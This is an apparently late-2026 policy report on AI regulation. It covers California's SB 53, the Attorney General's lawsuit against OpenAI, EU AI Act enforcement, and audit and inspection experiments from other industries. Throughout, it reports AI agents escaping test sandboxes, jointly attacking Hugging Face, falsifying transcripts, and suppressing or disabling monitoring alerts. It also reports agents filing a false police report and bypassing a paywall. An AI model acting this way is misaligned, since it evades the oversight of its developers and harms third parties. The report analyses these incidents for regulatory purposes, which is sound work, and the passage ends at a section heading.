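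There is a good argument on the other side. The act defines catastrophic risk partly by what a model does, including carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evading the developer's control, and the agents did both. The condition also concerns risk, so the damage need not have happened. If about 700 agents can attack a company together while their developer remains unaware for days, a much more damaging attack becomes easier to imagine. But the act doesn't define "materially" or set a baseline for the increase in risk, so reasonable officials could disagree.

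Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the emergency office, told the August hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. He spoke on 10 August, 16 days before METR published its evidence of falsified transcripts. But OpenAI had the transcripts all along, and its duty to report would have depended on what it had discovered, not on what the public knew. The Attorney General, who enforces the act, or a court could also interpret it differently.

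A later discovery fits the fourth category better. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents deployed inside the company were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). If agents did this during ordinary work, the exemption for evaluations wouldn't apply, and they would have subverted monitoring directly. The state would still have to show deception and increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI may have filed a report about it, but the public wouldn't know, because such reports are exempt from public-records requests.

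Smaller incidents fall well outside the definition. In a lawsuit, four advocacy groups list an AI agent's attempt to hack a university's digital library, a false report to the Philadelphia police and the bypassing of a paywall around Georgia's vote counts. A law about catastrophes can reasonably ignore a bypassed paywall, but a rising number of such events could be the earliest sign that developers are losing control of their agents, and SB 53 gives the state no way to count them.

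Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the committee chair, told the August hearing it was "no secret" that no frontier company met the law's thresholds for an incident report when the law passed. Legislators were so writing for more dangerous systems than those they knew. They expected to recognize such systems by injuries or deception, but the first serious case came through a hacking test.

### The Attorney General's lawsuit

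California did act on the incident in another way. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation and subpoenaed OpenAI in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. On 16 November he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco Superior Court.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about how carefully it tested them. OpenAI had said that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure sandboxes. Bonta says the company ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, and kept testing despite having evidence that its security was inadequate. He calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable".

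The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites only the state's Unfair Competition Law and a Civil Code section on public nuisance, not SB 53. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* lists the same two claims. The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A public nuisance is conduct that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people.

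SB 53 could still support a claim under the Unfair Competition Law, which lets a plaintiff treat a violation of another statute as an unlawful business practice. Bonta alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which resembles the SB 53 offence of not following a published framework. But an internal policy isn't necessarily part of that framework, so the allegation alone doesn't amount to an SB 53 claim.

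The older laws offer Bonta remedies that SB 53 lacks. He wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the alleged misconduct. He also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. At that rate, 200 violations proved against both named defendants would total $1 million, the same as SB 53's penalty, and California courts have sometimes counted a separate violation for each person misled.

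These laws also fit the incident without a special definition. A court can ask whether OpenAI's statements about its testing were misleading, or whether the danger to others outweighed the value of the tests, even if no one was injured and no model deceived anybody. The disadvantage is that a developer can't look up in advance what precautions the nuisance law requires for a hacking test, and if a court objected to testing without the usual safeguards, developers might test less. Bonta's stronger argument is about the missing oversight, because OpenAI could have monitored the agents more closely and still measured what they could do.

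Much of the suit concerns OpenAI's alleged failure to share information. Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. He also alleges that the company obstructed the state's investigations and withheld the full list of incidents it knew about (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*).

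According to the complaint, OpenAI told the Attorney General's office during the investigation that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. IBTimes UK cautions that the company reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been brief and harmless. The figure is larger than the number of incidents OpenAI had described in detail, and it became public through the lawsuit.

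OpenAI rejects the suit's account of its conduct. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, as saying that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said that since the incident the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to address misaligned behaviour, and that it would keep working with the Attorney General. He told the Associated Press that the effort included publishing technical and independent reports, strengthening safeguards and creating a framework for recognising agents that depart from the company's instructions.

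The claim about being singled out is somewhat persuasive, since Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their systems entered other organisations' systems without permission. But it doesn't address the allegation that OpenAI's statements about its safeguards were false. Bonta's charge that OpenAI withheld information could also be true despite the reports OpenAI published, because a company can describe one incident at length and say little about 80 others.

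No court has ruled on these allegations, and at least one detail in the complaint differs from OpenAI's chronology. The state says OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. OpenAI's August report says an internal alarm on 19 July, after Hugging Face's public announcement, led it to investigate its own systems. The difference may matter at trial because the state's case rests partly on whether OpenAI's monitoring worked at all.

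Private groups are trying a similar route against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. In *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen and two other organisations argue that the companies have no realistic plan to prevent harm from systems they don't fully understand. The groups rely heavily on the companies' own warnings about catastrophe. Only the Attorney General can seek SB 53's penalty. Under the Unfair Competition Law, private plaintiffs must also show that they lost money or property because of the conduct they are challenging, which may be hard for groups that are mainly worried about a future disaster.

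### Evidence first, or stronger duties first

Defenders of SB 53 can reply that its main purpose was to gather evidence, not to punish incidents of this kind. The Carnegie Endowment report that Ziosi co-wrote describes an "evidence dilemma" in which legislators may entrench rules that don't work if they regulate AI too early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. The report presents SB 53's evidence-gathering, which it calls "trust but verify", as a way to ease this dilemma.

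This is a sensible standard for a first law and a fair one for judging 2026. The law produced public frameworks, which outsiders used to find apparent breaches. It did much less to bring incidents to light. Hugging Face detected the July attack itself, OpenAI voluntarily disclosed its role and invited investigators in, and the figure of 80 came from the Attorney General's inquiry. Officials may have learned more from confidential filings, but the emergency office read the law as excluding the most important incident of the year.

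Verification under the "trust but verify" approach is also limited so far. California can require documents, but the act doesn't provide for anyone to enter a laboratory and check them. The Carnegie report acknowledges that the state must get better at evaluation and ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents. It treats how detailed frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports as open questions of implementation. Better implementation could make frameworks more specific, but it can't extend the reporting duty to incidents that the statute leaves out.

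Three contributors to the report have since taken jobs with organisations affected by the law: one writer at the California emergency office, another at Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group at OpenAI. The report discloses all three moves and says that each person did the work before changing jobs. The moves don't discredit the report's argument, but they illustrate how small the pool of experts is that regulators and developers both recruit from.

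State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, now thinks California made a mistake in rejecting his earlier bill, SB 1047. That bill would have required developers to determine whether their models could cause mass death or cripple public infrastructure, to undergo yearly outside audits and to be able to shut a model down. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. In July 2026 Wiener told KQED that he still considered SB 53 strong. In September he told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face incident.

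He is probably right about reporting. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours of an incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm in one of several ways, including a model acting autonomously without a user's request and a critical failure of the developer's controls. Both descriptions fit the July attack, and neither requires deception or an injury. OpenAI could still have argued that the incident did not demonstrably increase that risk, so the most difficult question under SB 53 would have remained in a slightly different form.

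It is less clear that SB 1047 would have prevented the attack. Being able to shut a model down doesn't help a developer that hasn't noticed what the model is doing, and in June OpenAI's staff knew about the message board and let the test continue. An audit might have exposed weak isolation or poor monitoring, but only if it happened before the tests and the auditor examined internal research as well as products for sale. Calvin claims only that the state could have started working on mandatory audits and preventive duties sooner. A former OpenAI employee put the head start at about two years.

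Newsom's office answers that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two members of Congress who opposed SB 1047, told Mission Local they had no regrets, and Khanna said the federal government was better placed to regulate. But there is no comprehensive federal law on AI, so the gap in reporting remains for now.

The two positions are closer than they look. The case for SB 1047 is partly about lost time, while the Carnegie report's defence of SB 53 depends on California using the evidence it gathers. SB 53 will have served its purpose if legislators respond to the July incident by widening the definition of what must be reported, even though the decisive evidence came from elsewhere. Otherwise, the state will keep learning about serious incidents as it could have without the law, from victims and press releases.

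### What could be repaired

The most direct fix is to change what triggers a report. Arnold and Llerena would base reporting on whether the government would learn something new about risk from an event. Under their approach, a developer might report an event because it was unexpected, revealed advanced ability in a dangerous field such as biology or hacking, or exposed a failure of safety or security. The July attack qualifies on all three grounds. An incident in which agents disabled monitoring would also qualify, even if nobody could prove deception.

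Arnold and Llerena argue that a wide reporting duty would not burden companies too much if the reports were brief, and that laws could require longer disclosures only for the narrower categories they cover today. When a quick report would distract staff from containing an incident, the developer could send a bare notice first and the details later. For less urgent matters, developers could report periodically and officials could combine the figures. A developer with 80 losses of control might then file one quarterly table instead of 80 reports.

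Officials would also need the power to ask questions. Arnold and Llerena want an agency that can investigate after a serious event and refine the categories by regulation, without waiting for a new statute each time models change. Bonta's experience supports the investigative power but also shows its limits, since he already had subpoenas and, by his account, still received mostly public material. Such a power adds little if the recipient of a request can delay for months and the state lacks staff who know what to ask for.

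California has also considered regulating AI auditors. The 2025 version of AB 1405 would require them to enrol with the state and would let the public report their misconduct. The 2025 version of SB 813 would have let the Attorney General designate private bodies to certify developers, and certified developers would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over injury or damage. Such a defence gives developers a reason to seek certification, but also a reason to prefer lenient certifiers.

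New York and Illinois address different weaknesses in the California model. New York's RAISE Act creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers, which could give the state full-time staff to read filings. That should help with complaints like September's, where the evidence is public and someone needs to act on it. Illinois's audits, which begin in 2028, would help more with complaints like February's. An auditor with access to OpenAI's records could establish which safeguards protected GPT-5.3-Codex at release, but not what an ambiguous sentence required.

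New York and Illinois have not fixed the definition they share with California, so another incident like the one involving Hugging Face would raise the same doubts in all three states about whether it had to be reported. New York's shorter deadline would not help if the incident did not have to be reported.

### Which failures were whose

| Episode | Kind of failure | What is established | What remains in dispute |
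|---|---|---|---|
| No required report on Hugging Face | Design | The emergency office said the threshold was not met | Whether a court would agree |
| GPT-5.3-Codex safeguards | Design, perhaps also compliance | OpenAI called its own wording ambiguous | Whether it broke its framework |
| Missing risk tiers for GPT-5.6 and Astra | Probably compliance | The published model documents contain no tiers | Whether their absence broke the law |
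| OpenAI's testing and public statements | Compliance with older laws | The attack happened and OpenAI missed warnings | Whether its conduct was unlawful or its statements misleading |
| Answers to the subpoenas | Compliance with an investigation | The state considers them inadequate | Whether OpenAI improperly withheld information |

Enforcement is the hardest part of the law to judge after one year, because an investigation may be under way without the public knowing, and a careful prosecutor might prefer to bring a broad case under familiar laws before testing a new one. Bonta's lawsuit shows that the state is willing to confront a leading developer, but it is weaker evidence that developers should fear enforcement under SB 53 itself.

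The missing risk tiers would make a good first case because the Attorney General wouldn't need to prove an injury, interpret deception or reconstruct what hundreds of agents did. If he sought a penalty, developers would learn that they must carry out the procedures they publish. If OpenAI persuaded him or a court that it doesn't have to make the assessments its framework describes, legislators would see that the duty to follow a framework is weaker than they intended.

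## The European Union's first months of enforcement

Unlike SB 53, the EU's AI Act lets officials demand access to a model and test it themselves. The European Commission, the EU's executive, gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, twelve days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face break-in. By early December the Commission's AI Office had sent developers several rounds of questions, but the Commission had not announced a formal evaluation, an order or a fine under these powers.

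### The duties and the Code of Practice

The Act's duties apply to "providers", the companies that place a model on the EU market, wherever they are based. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it for the authorities and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the content used to train it, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

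The Act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations pose "systemic risk", so their providers must also notify the Commission and ensure that the models are safe and secure, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. Providers must address risks such as weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, threats to fundamental rights and loss of control.

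The Act leaves the practical details of these duties to a voluntary Code of Practice, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Providers that sign and follow the Code can use it to show compliance, and the Commission promises them less paperwork and more legal certainty. Those that don't sign have the same duties but must show compliance in another way.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta did not sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

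Signatures are a poor measure of compliance. Mistral signed although it had not published the safety framework it promised at Seoul. Meta had published one and could meet every duty in the Act without signing.

The duties began on 2 August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, calls supervision in that year "very cooperative". Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply, which reduces coverage. Part of that loss may be permanent, since a provider that withdraws an old model before the deadline may never have to document it.

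### From a question to a fine

The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) outlines powers that run from requests for information to fines.

| Step | What the Commission can do | Known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information | Require documents and answers | Requests to more than 30 companies in August, and later questions to OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Evaluation | Test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so | None announced |
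| Corrective measures | Require a provider to end a breach or reduce a systemic risk | None announced |
| Restriction | Limit a model's availability in the EU or remove it from the market | None announced |
| Fine | Charge up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None announced |

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, sets out the procedure. For an evaluation, the Commission can require access to a model's weights, its source code and the computers that run it, up to the level of access the provider's own employees have. It can also make the provider switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. Otherwise, the provider could see the test questions and train its next model to pass them. Before appointing an outside expert, the Commission must consider any contracts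 the expert has had with the provider over at least the previous 12 months.

The Commission doesn't have to take these steps in order. It can investigate before it opens formal proceedings, and in an urgent case it can keep a model off the market on a prima facie finding of a breach, one that appears sound before a full inquiry. A fine takes longer because the Commission must first send the provider its preliminary findings, give it at least 21 days to reply and let it see the evidence. An emergency order could therefore reduce risk much sooner than a fine, but the Commission would have to act on less information.

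A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave the AI Office further powers over AI systems that a company builds on its own model, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT. According to an article published by Mondaq, officials can inspect the company's premises and interview people there in those cases. The detailed rules for fines involving such systems were still a draft in October, when the Commission opened a consultation that ran until 9 November. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Commission would have five years to impose a fine, and that certain investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years.

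### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler. A Commission spokesman had confirmed the requests by 26 August (Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*), so Mondaq's date of 29 August can't be right.

The August requests to providers of general-purpose models were binding, although they were titled "Simple request for information". They were based on Article 91 of the Act, and Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider that doesn't comply with such a request. A company can ignore a simple request about an AI system, though it risks a fine if it sends a misleading reply.

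The Commission sent two sets of requests. In one, it asked about safety, security, independent outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. It did not name the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published a training-data summary and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office about compliance.

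This second set is a rare official count of visible non-compliance. A summary is either on a company's website or missing, so counting takes much less judgement than scoring voluntary promises. These companies had gone a year without publishing, which also suggests how a duty works when nobody can enforce it.

Converting the count into a rate requires knowing how many companies had to publish a summary, and the Commission's announcement of the start of enforcement doesn't give that number. Thirty missing summaries would mean a failure rate of at least 60% if 50 companies had to publish, but at least 15% if 200 did.

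The count could be too low, because it leaves out companies that had no summary but were talking to the AI Office. It could also be too high, because some recipients may sell only models released before August 2025 and so have until 2027 to comply, and others may persuade the AI Office that the Act doesn't cover them. Borak also gives "more than 30" as the total for both sets of requests. If that is right, the number of companies without a summary would be somewhat smaller.

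Even an exact compliance rate would be little help in judging catastrophic risk. A training-data summary mainly helps authors and other rights holders find out whether a company used their work, and the companies that have not published one may include few of the developers with the most dangerous models.

### What the Commission asked about the escapes

On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, this time about the models that had escaped from tests. Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission still had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). She added that the companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing.

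The EU's reporting duty thus brought in the kind of reports that California's emergency office thought California law didn't require. But individual reports don show how often escapes happen, so the Commission now wants to know how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU and how the companies changed their safety practices afterwards. It has also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

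Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the escapes happened during tests. A Commission official answered that the Act doesn't apply during testing but does apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, which the official said had happened with Hugging Face (Punto Informatico, *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*).

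The weakness in the official's answer is that the exemption depends on whether a model is already on the market, and a break-in at another company doesn't put a model on sale. The Commission has a better argument in Article 55, which requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks from developing a model as well as from selling it. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research (Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*).

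OpenAI's release of a GPT-5.6 preview in June may also help the Commission, because GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models involved in the July attack. If customers in the EU could already use the same model, OpenAI would have difficulty arguing that the model was still awaiting release. The timing of the attack could help OpenAI, because the Commission could not impose fines until August, but the September escape happened after that.

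If the lawyers are right, the Act doesn't cover the internal tests in which the most serious known incidents of 2026 began, and it covers much less than its low compute threshold suggests.

Some news reports in October described the Commission's questions as an investigation. According to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. Its spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* reports that the replies arrived on 24 November. More than four months after the Hugging Face attack, the Commission was still at the first step, gathering information.

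### Who can check the answers

Soares reports that the AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, including 34 in its regulation and compliance team and 38 in its AI safety team. The Commission proposed adding 38 more staff. According to Soares, this expansion still depended on the EU's 2027 budget, though Fortune (2026) described it as already under way.

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that Pour Demain, a think tank, has recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. If everyone in the two teams worked on that supervision and all the new staff joined them, the total would be 110, which is 50 short. Pour Demain's number is a judgement about future work, so the gap doesn't prove that the office is failing now. Outside help narrows the gap somewhat. The office can consult a panel of 60 independent scientists, and the European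 Commission has invited bids for technical assistance that includes evaluating the safety of AI agents.

Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigns for strict enforcement, thinks the office should focus its staff on the few providers with the most capable models. This makes sense for catastrophic risk, where one missed danger at a leading developer could do more harm than 30 missing summaries. But the Act also protects rights holders, who would lose out if nobody pursued the smaller companies.

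Access to models has been a more immediate obstacle than numbers. In May, before its powers began, the Commission depended on companies to offer access. According to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*, OpenAI had offered access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, but four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had produced no agreement, and only Britain's AI Security Institute had tested Mythos directly.

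By September, ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* presents this as one of the first clear examples of the system the Act was designed to create. ENISA's testing differs from an evaluation under Article 92, which the Commission carries out itself or through experts it appoints. The timing is consistent with companies becoming more willing to share once the Commission could order them to, but both also had other reasons to cooperate after the summer's incidents.

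An evaluation would also let the office check what the companies said in their replies about their own tests and monitoring. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil-society organisations and supporters including the computer scientist Stuart Russell argue that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results.

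### Dialogue or early penalties

The same letter calls on the Commission to follow its questions with any further steps needed, up to fines and removal from the market. An earlier letter, which SaferAI helped organise before the Commission's powers took effect, argued that the regime's credibility depended on using penalties in appropriate cases. Touzet told Soares that the first three to six months "are likely to set the tone for years". If companies see no consequences during that period, they may not expect any later.

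The Commission prefers what an official called a "constructive dialogue" with providers. This approach is practical because the AI Office needs the companies to explain their models and report incidents promptly, and a developer that expects a fine may have its lawyers write every answer. The Commission could also lose its first case in court, and a ruling that the Act doesn't cover internal tests would weaken its position with every other developer.

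Companies and the US government object to the Act's cost and reach. When the EU announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, President Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". Industry opinion is mixed, though. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small European technology firms, complained after the Hugging Face break-in that Europe's response had been "silence".

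Touzet's argument for acting early is persuasive, but it doesn't require the Commission to begin with its hardest case. The Commission could start with a company that ignores a binding request, or still has no training-data summary after the AI Office has asked for one, because it can prove those breaches without deciding how the Act applies to tests. A fine would show other companies that the Commission will enforce such requests. It would be much weaker evidence that the Commission is prepared to confront a leading American developer over safety, which is what the dispute is mainly about.

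Proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic would be better evidence of that. Touzet's window runs from early November 2026 to early February 2027, so proceedings opened in December or January would fall within it. Opening a case doesn't commit the Commission to a fine, and a binding promise from the companies to monitor their tests could reduce risk more than a fine would.

### Rules delayed before they began

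A rule can also lose effect when its start is postponed. Besides extending the AI Office's powers, the Digital Omnibus on AI delayed the Act's duties for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used to choose job applicants or decide who gets a loan. These duties were due to start in August 2026 but will now start 16 months later, on 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the duties are delayed by a year, to 2 August 2028. The Omnibus left the powers over general-purpose models in place, so it did not delay the requests to frontier developers.

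The main reason given for the delay was that companies did not yet have the standards, specifications and guidelines they needed to comply. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the postponement was meant to give companies these before the duties began. Technical standards turn a general duty, such as using suitable data, into steps that a company can follow and an inspector can check.

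The Commission had proposed to tie the start of the duties to the readiness of these materials, with December 2027 as the latest date for most systems. Legislators chose fixed dates instead (A&O Shearman, 2026). Companies can plan around a fixed date, but the duties will not start earlier even if the standards are ready sooner.

Unclear duties lower fidelity, but that alone doesn't justify waiting. Suppose the rules would have achieved 30% of their ideal effect for the first 16 months, while standards were missing, and 60% afterwards. Over five years, they would have averaged 52%. With the delay, they achieve nothing for 16 months and then 60%, an average of 44%. Waiting reduces more risk only if starting early would do lasting damage, for example because companies would build poor procedures and keep them. In this example, starting early would have to lower the later figure from 60% to below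 about 49%.

The stronger argument for the delay is that companies might otherwise have paid for compliance work that the standards later made useless. Legislators had to weigh that saving against 16 months without the protection, and probably a longer loss for some people. The Act largely exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. If that cut-off moves with the starting date, a hiring system first sold in 2027 could stay exempt for as long as its maker doesn't significantly change the design.

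## Field experiments and enforcement records from other regulated industries

Nobody can yet measure what the California and EU laws have achieved, because their first cases are unresolved and no government exempted a random group of developers to serve as a comparison. Researchers have better evidence from other areas of regulation, including randomised experiments that tested auditors and inspectors. In a randomised experiment, chance decides which firms face a new rule, so the two groups start out alike on average, and any clear difference that emerges later is probably due to the rule. The evidence on hiring software, car emissions and smuggled AI chips comes from outsiders who measured or estimated how far practice departed from the rules.

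### Auditors chosen by the companies they audit

The Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its dirtier factories to submit a yearly pollution audit since 1996, when its High Court set up the system because government inspections were failing. Each factory chooses and pays an audit firm, which visits three times a year, measures the pollutants in the factory's waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the factory and the state regulator.

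The audit system had strict rules. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years running, and an auditor that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate. A factory that filed no audit could lose its water and electricity. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of factory in the area, cost about 40,000 rupees. But factories reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

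Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement among 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly selected about half of the factories for a reform that ran through 2009 and 2010. Each of these factories had to use an auditor whom the researchers picked at random. The researchers paid the auditors from a central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees regardless of what the report said. Independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the half of the auditors whose readings came closest to these back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

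Near the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked some factories under the old system, where auditors had not been warned that this could happen. Those auditors had reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulate air pollution, but the colleges found that 59% did. The auditors had also reported 73% of readings between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the colleges found only 19% in that range. Many auditors seem to have written down a passing number without taking a measurement.

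The table gives the shares of readings within the limit for all eight pollutants, calculated from the study's estimates.

| Readings within the legal limit | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| According to the back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

Under the old system, at least a third of the passes were wrong. The reform removed about 80% of the difference but still left at least 8% of passes wrong. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new rules, so better auditors don't explain the improvement.

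About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at factories in both groups. It was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary), mainly because of a fall in water pollution. Part of this difference comes from a few extremely dirty factories in the other group. Capping their readings reduces the difference to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though the researchers had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

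Yet the share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The regulator's penalties explain why pollution could fall so much more than violations. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases when a factory exceeded the limit by less than half, but in over 70% when a reading was more than ten times the limit. The dirtiest factories had the most to fear from an honest report, and they made the reductions. A count of compliant factories would have missed nearly all of this benefit. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per factory and brought benefits worth $7,300.

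The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show which ones mattered. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy began to affect pay, which suggests that this change helped by itself. Higher fees alone would probably have achieved little, since an auditor nobody checks can keep the extra money and write the same report.

Under the White House accord of September 2026, each frontier AI developer hires its own auditor, the same arrangement that failed in Gujarat. The Illinois audits that begin in 2028 could work the same way unless the state controls who chooses and pays the auditor. The pressure on auditors to please their clients may be worse than in Gujarat, because with only five to ten US developers, an auditor that loses one client loses a large part of its possible business. Auditors also have a valuable reputation to protect, which works against this pressure.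 Duflo and colleagues think that auditors in a concentrated market have more reason to protect theirs, but add that recent American experience suggests this isn't enough without oversight.

A central fund would be easy to copy. Random assignment would be harder, because an auditor may need months to understand a developer's systems, and a new auditor every year would have to start again. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where learning about a client is expensive. Back-checks would be hardest to transfer. Two laboratories can measure the same waste water and compare results, but no comparable measurement shows whether a safety framework is adequate. A second team could still rerun a random sample of a developer's capability tests or check a sample of the alarms in its logs. It would have to redesign these checks often because tests change with each generation of models, whereas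 Gujarat's auditors measured the same pollutants throughout.

An honest audit must also reach someone who can act on it. Gujarat's regulator had cut off the utilities of about 10% of the factories in the year before the experiment, so accurate reports were a real threat. Under the accord, reports go only to a committee of the developer's own board, so an accurate report carries no comparable threat.

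### Why inspections worked in California and barely in Gujarat

Agencies tend to inspect workplaces where something has already gone wrong. Inspections can therefore look useless, because inspected workplaces have more injuries than others. They can also look more effective than they are, because an ordinary year often follows an unusually bad one. *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) warns that comparisons of inspected and uninspected workplaces can be highly inaccurate even after statistical adjustment.

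California's workplace safety agency chooses some of its inspections at random, which allows a fair comparison between inspected and uninspected workplaces. In *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not selected. Levine (2012) told Congress that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced employment, sales or firms' chances of survival.

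Extra inspections did little to reduce pollution in Gujarat. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) worked with the regulator to double the inspection rate at a group of factories, assigning the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly. The extra visits found fewer extreme violators than the regulator's usual visits did, because the regulator was already concentrating on the factories it suspected most. Half of the factories received less than one visit a year, while those the regulator expected to be dirtiest might receive ten.

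From these data the researchers modeled how the regulator chose which factories to visit. In their simulations, visits that the regulator assigned reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits. That ratio depends on the model's assumptions, but a plausible explanation is that random visits usually reach factories with little to clean up or little to fear. The regulator's choices were still far from ideal because it had poor information about which factories polluted most, and better monitoring would have reduced emissions further.

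The two results are compatible because the California study compared a random inspection with none, while the Gujarat experiment added visits to an existing programme. The state had already inspected nearly four in five of the factories in the audit study in the year before it began. A first visit can reveal hazards that a fifth won't. Motives probably matter too, because an employer pays part of the cost of an injury through compensation premiums, while a factory's neighbours suffer most of the harm from its pollution.

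There are so few frontier developers that an agency could visit them all, so targeting inspections would mean choosing which activities to examine within each company. An inspector who visited OpenAI in early July 2026 and asked about the next product might have missed the hacking tests in which agents were already leaving their sandboxes. To choose well, inspectors need some sign of a problem, such as an incident report or a tip from an employee. A reporting law that defines incidents narrowly therefore weakens later inspections as well as the record of incidents.

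Researchers would also have trouble repeating the California study with AI developers. Workplace injuries are common enough that researchers could detect a 9% drop across 818 workplaces. Suppose each of five AI developers had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year. The expected number of catastrophes over ten years would be 0.5, and inspections that cut the risk by 9% would lower it to 0.455. No study could detect that difference, although it might matter a great deal. Researchers would have to count more frequent events, such as sandbox escapes or alarms that staff ignored, and nobody has shown how closely those predict a catastrophe.

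### New York City's law on hiring software

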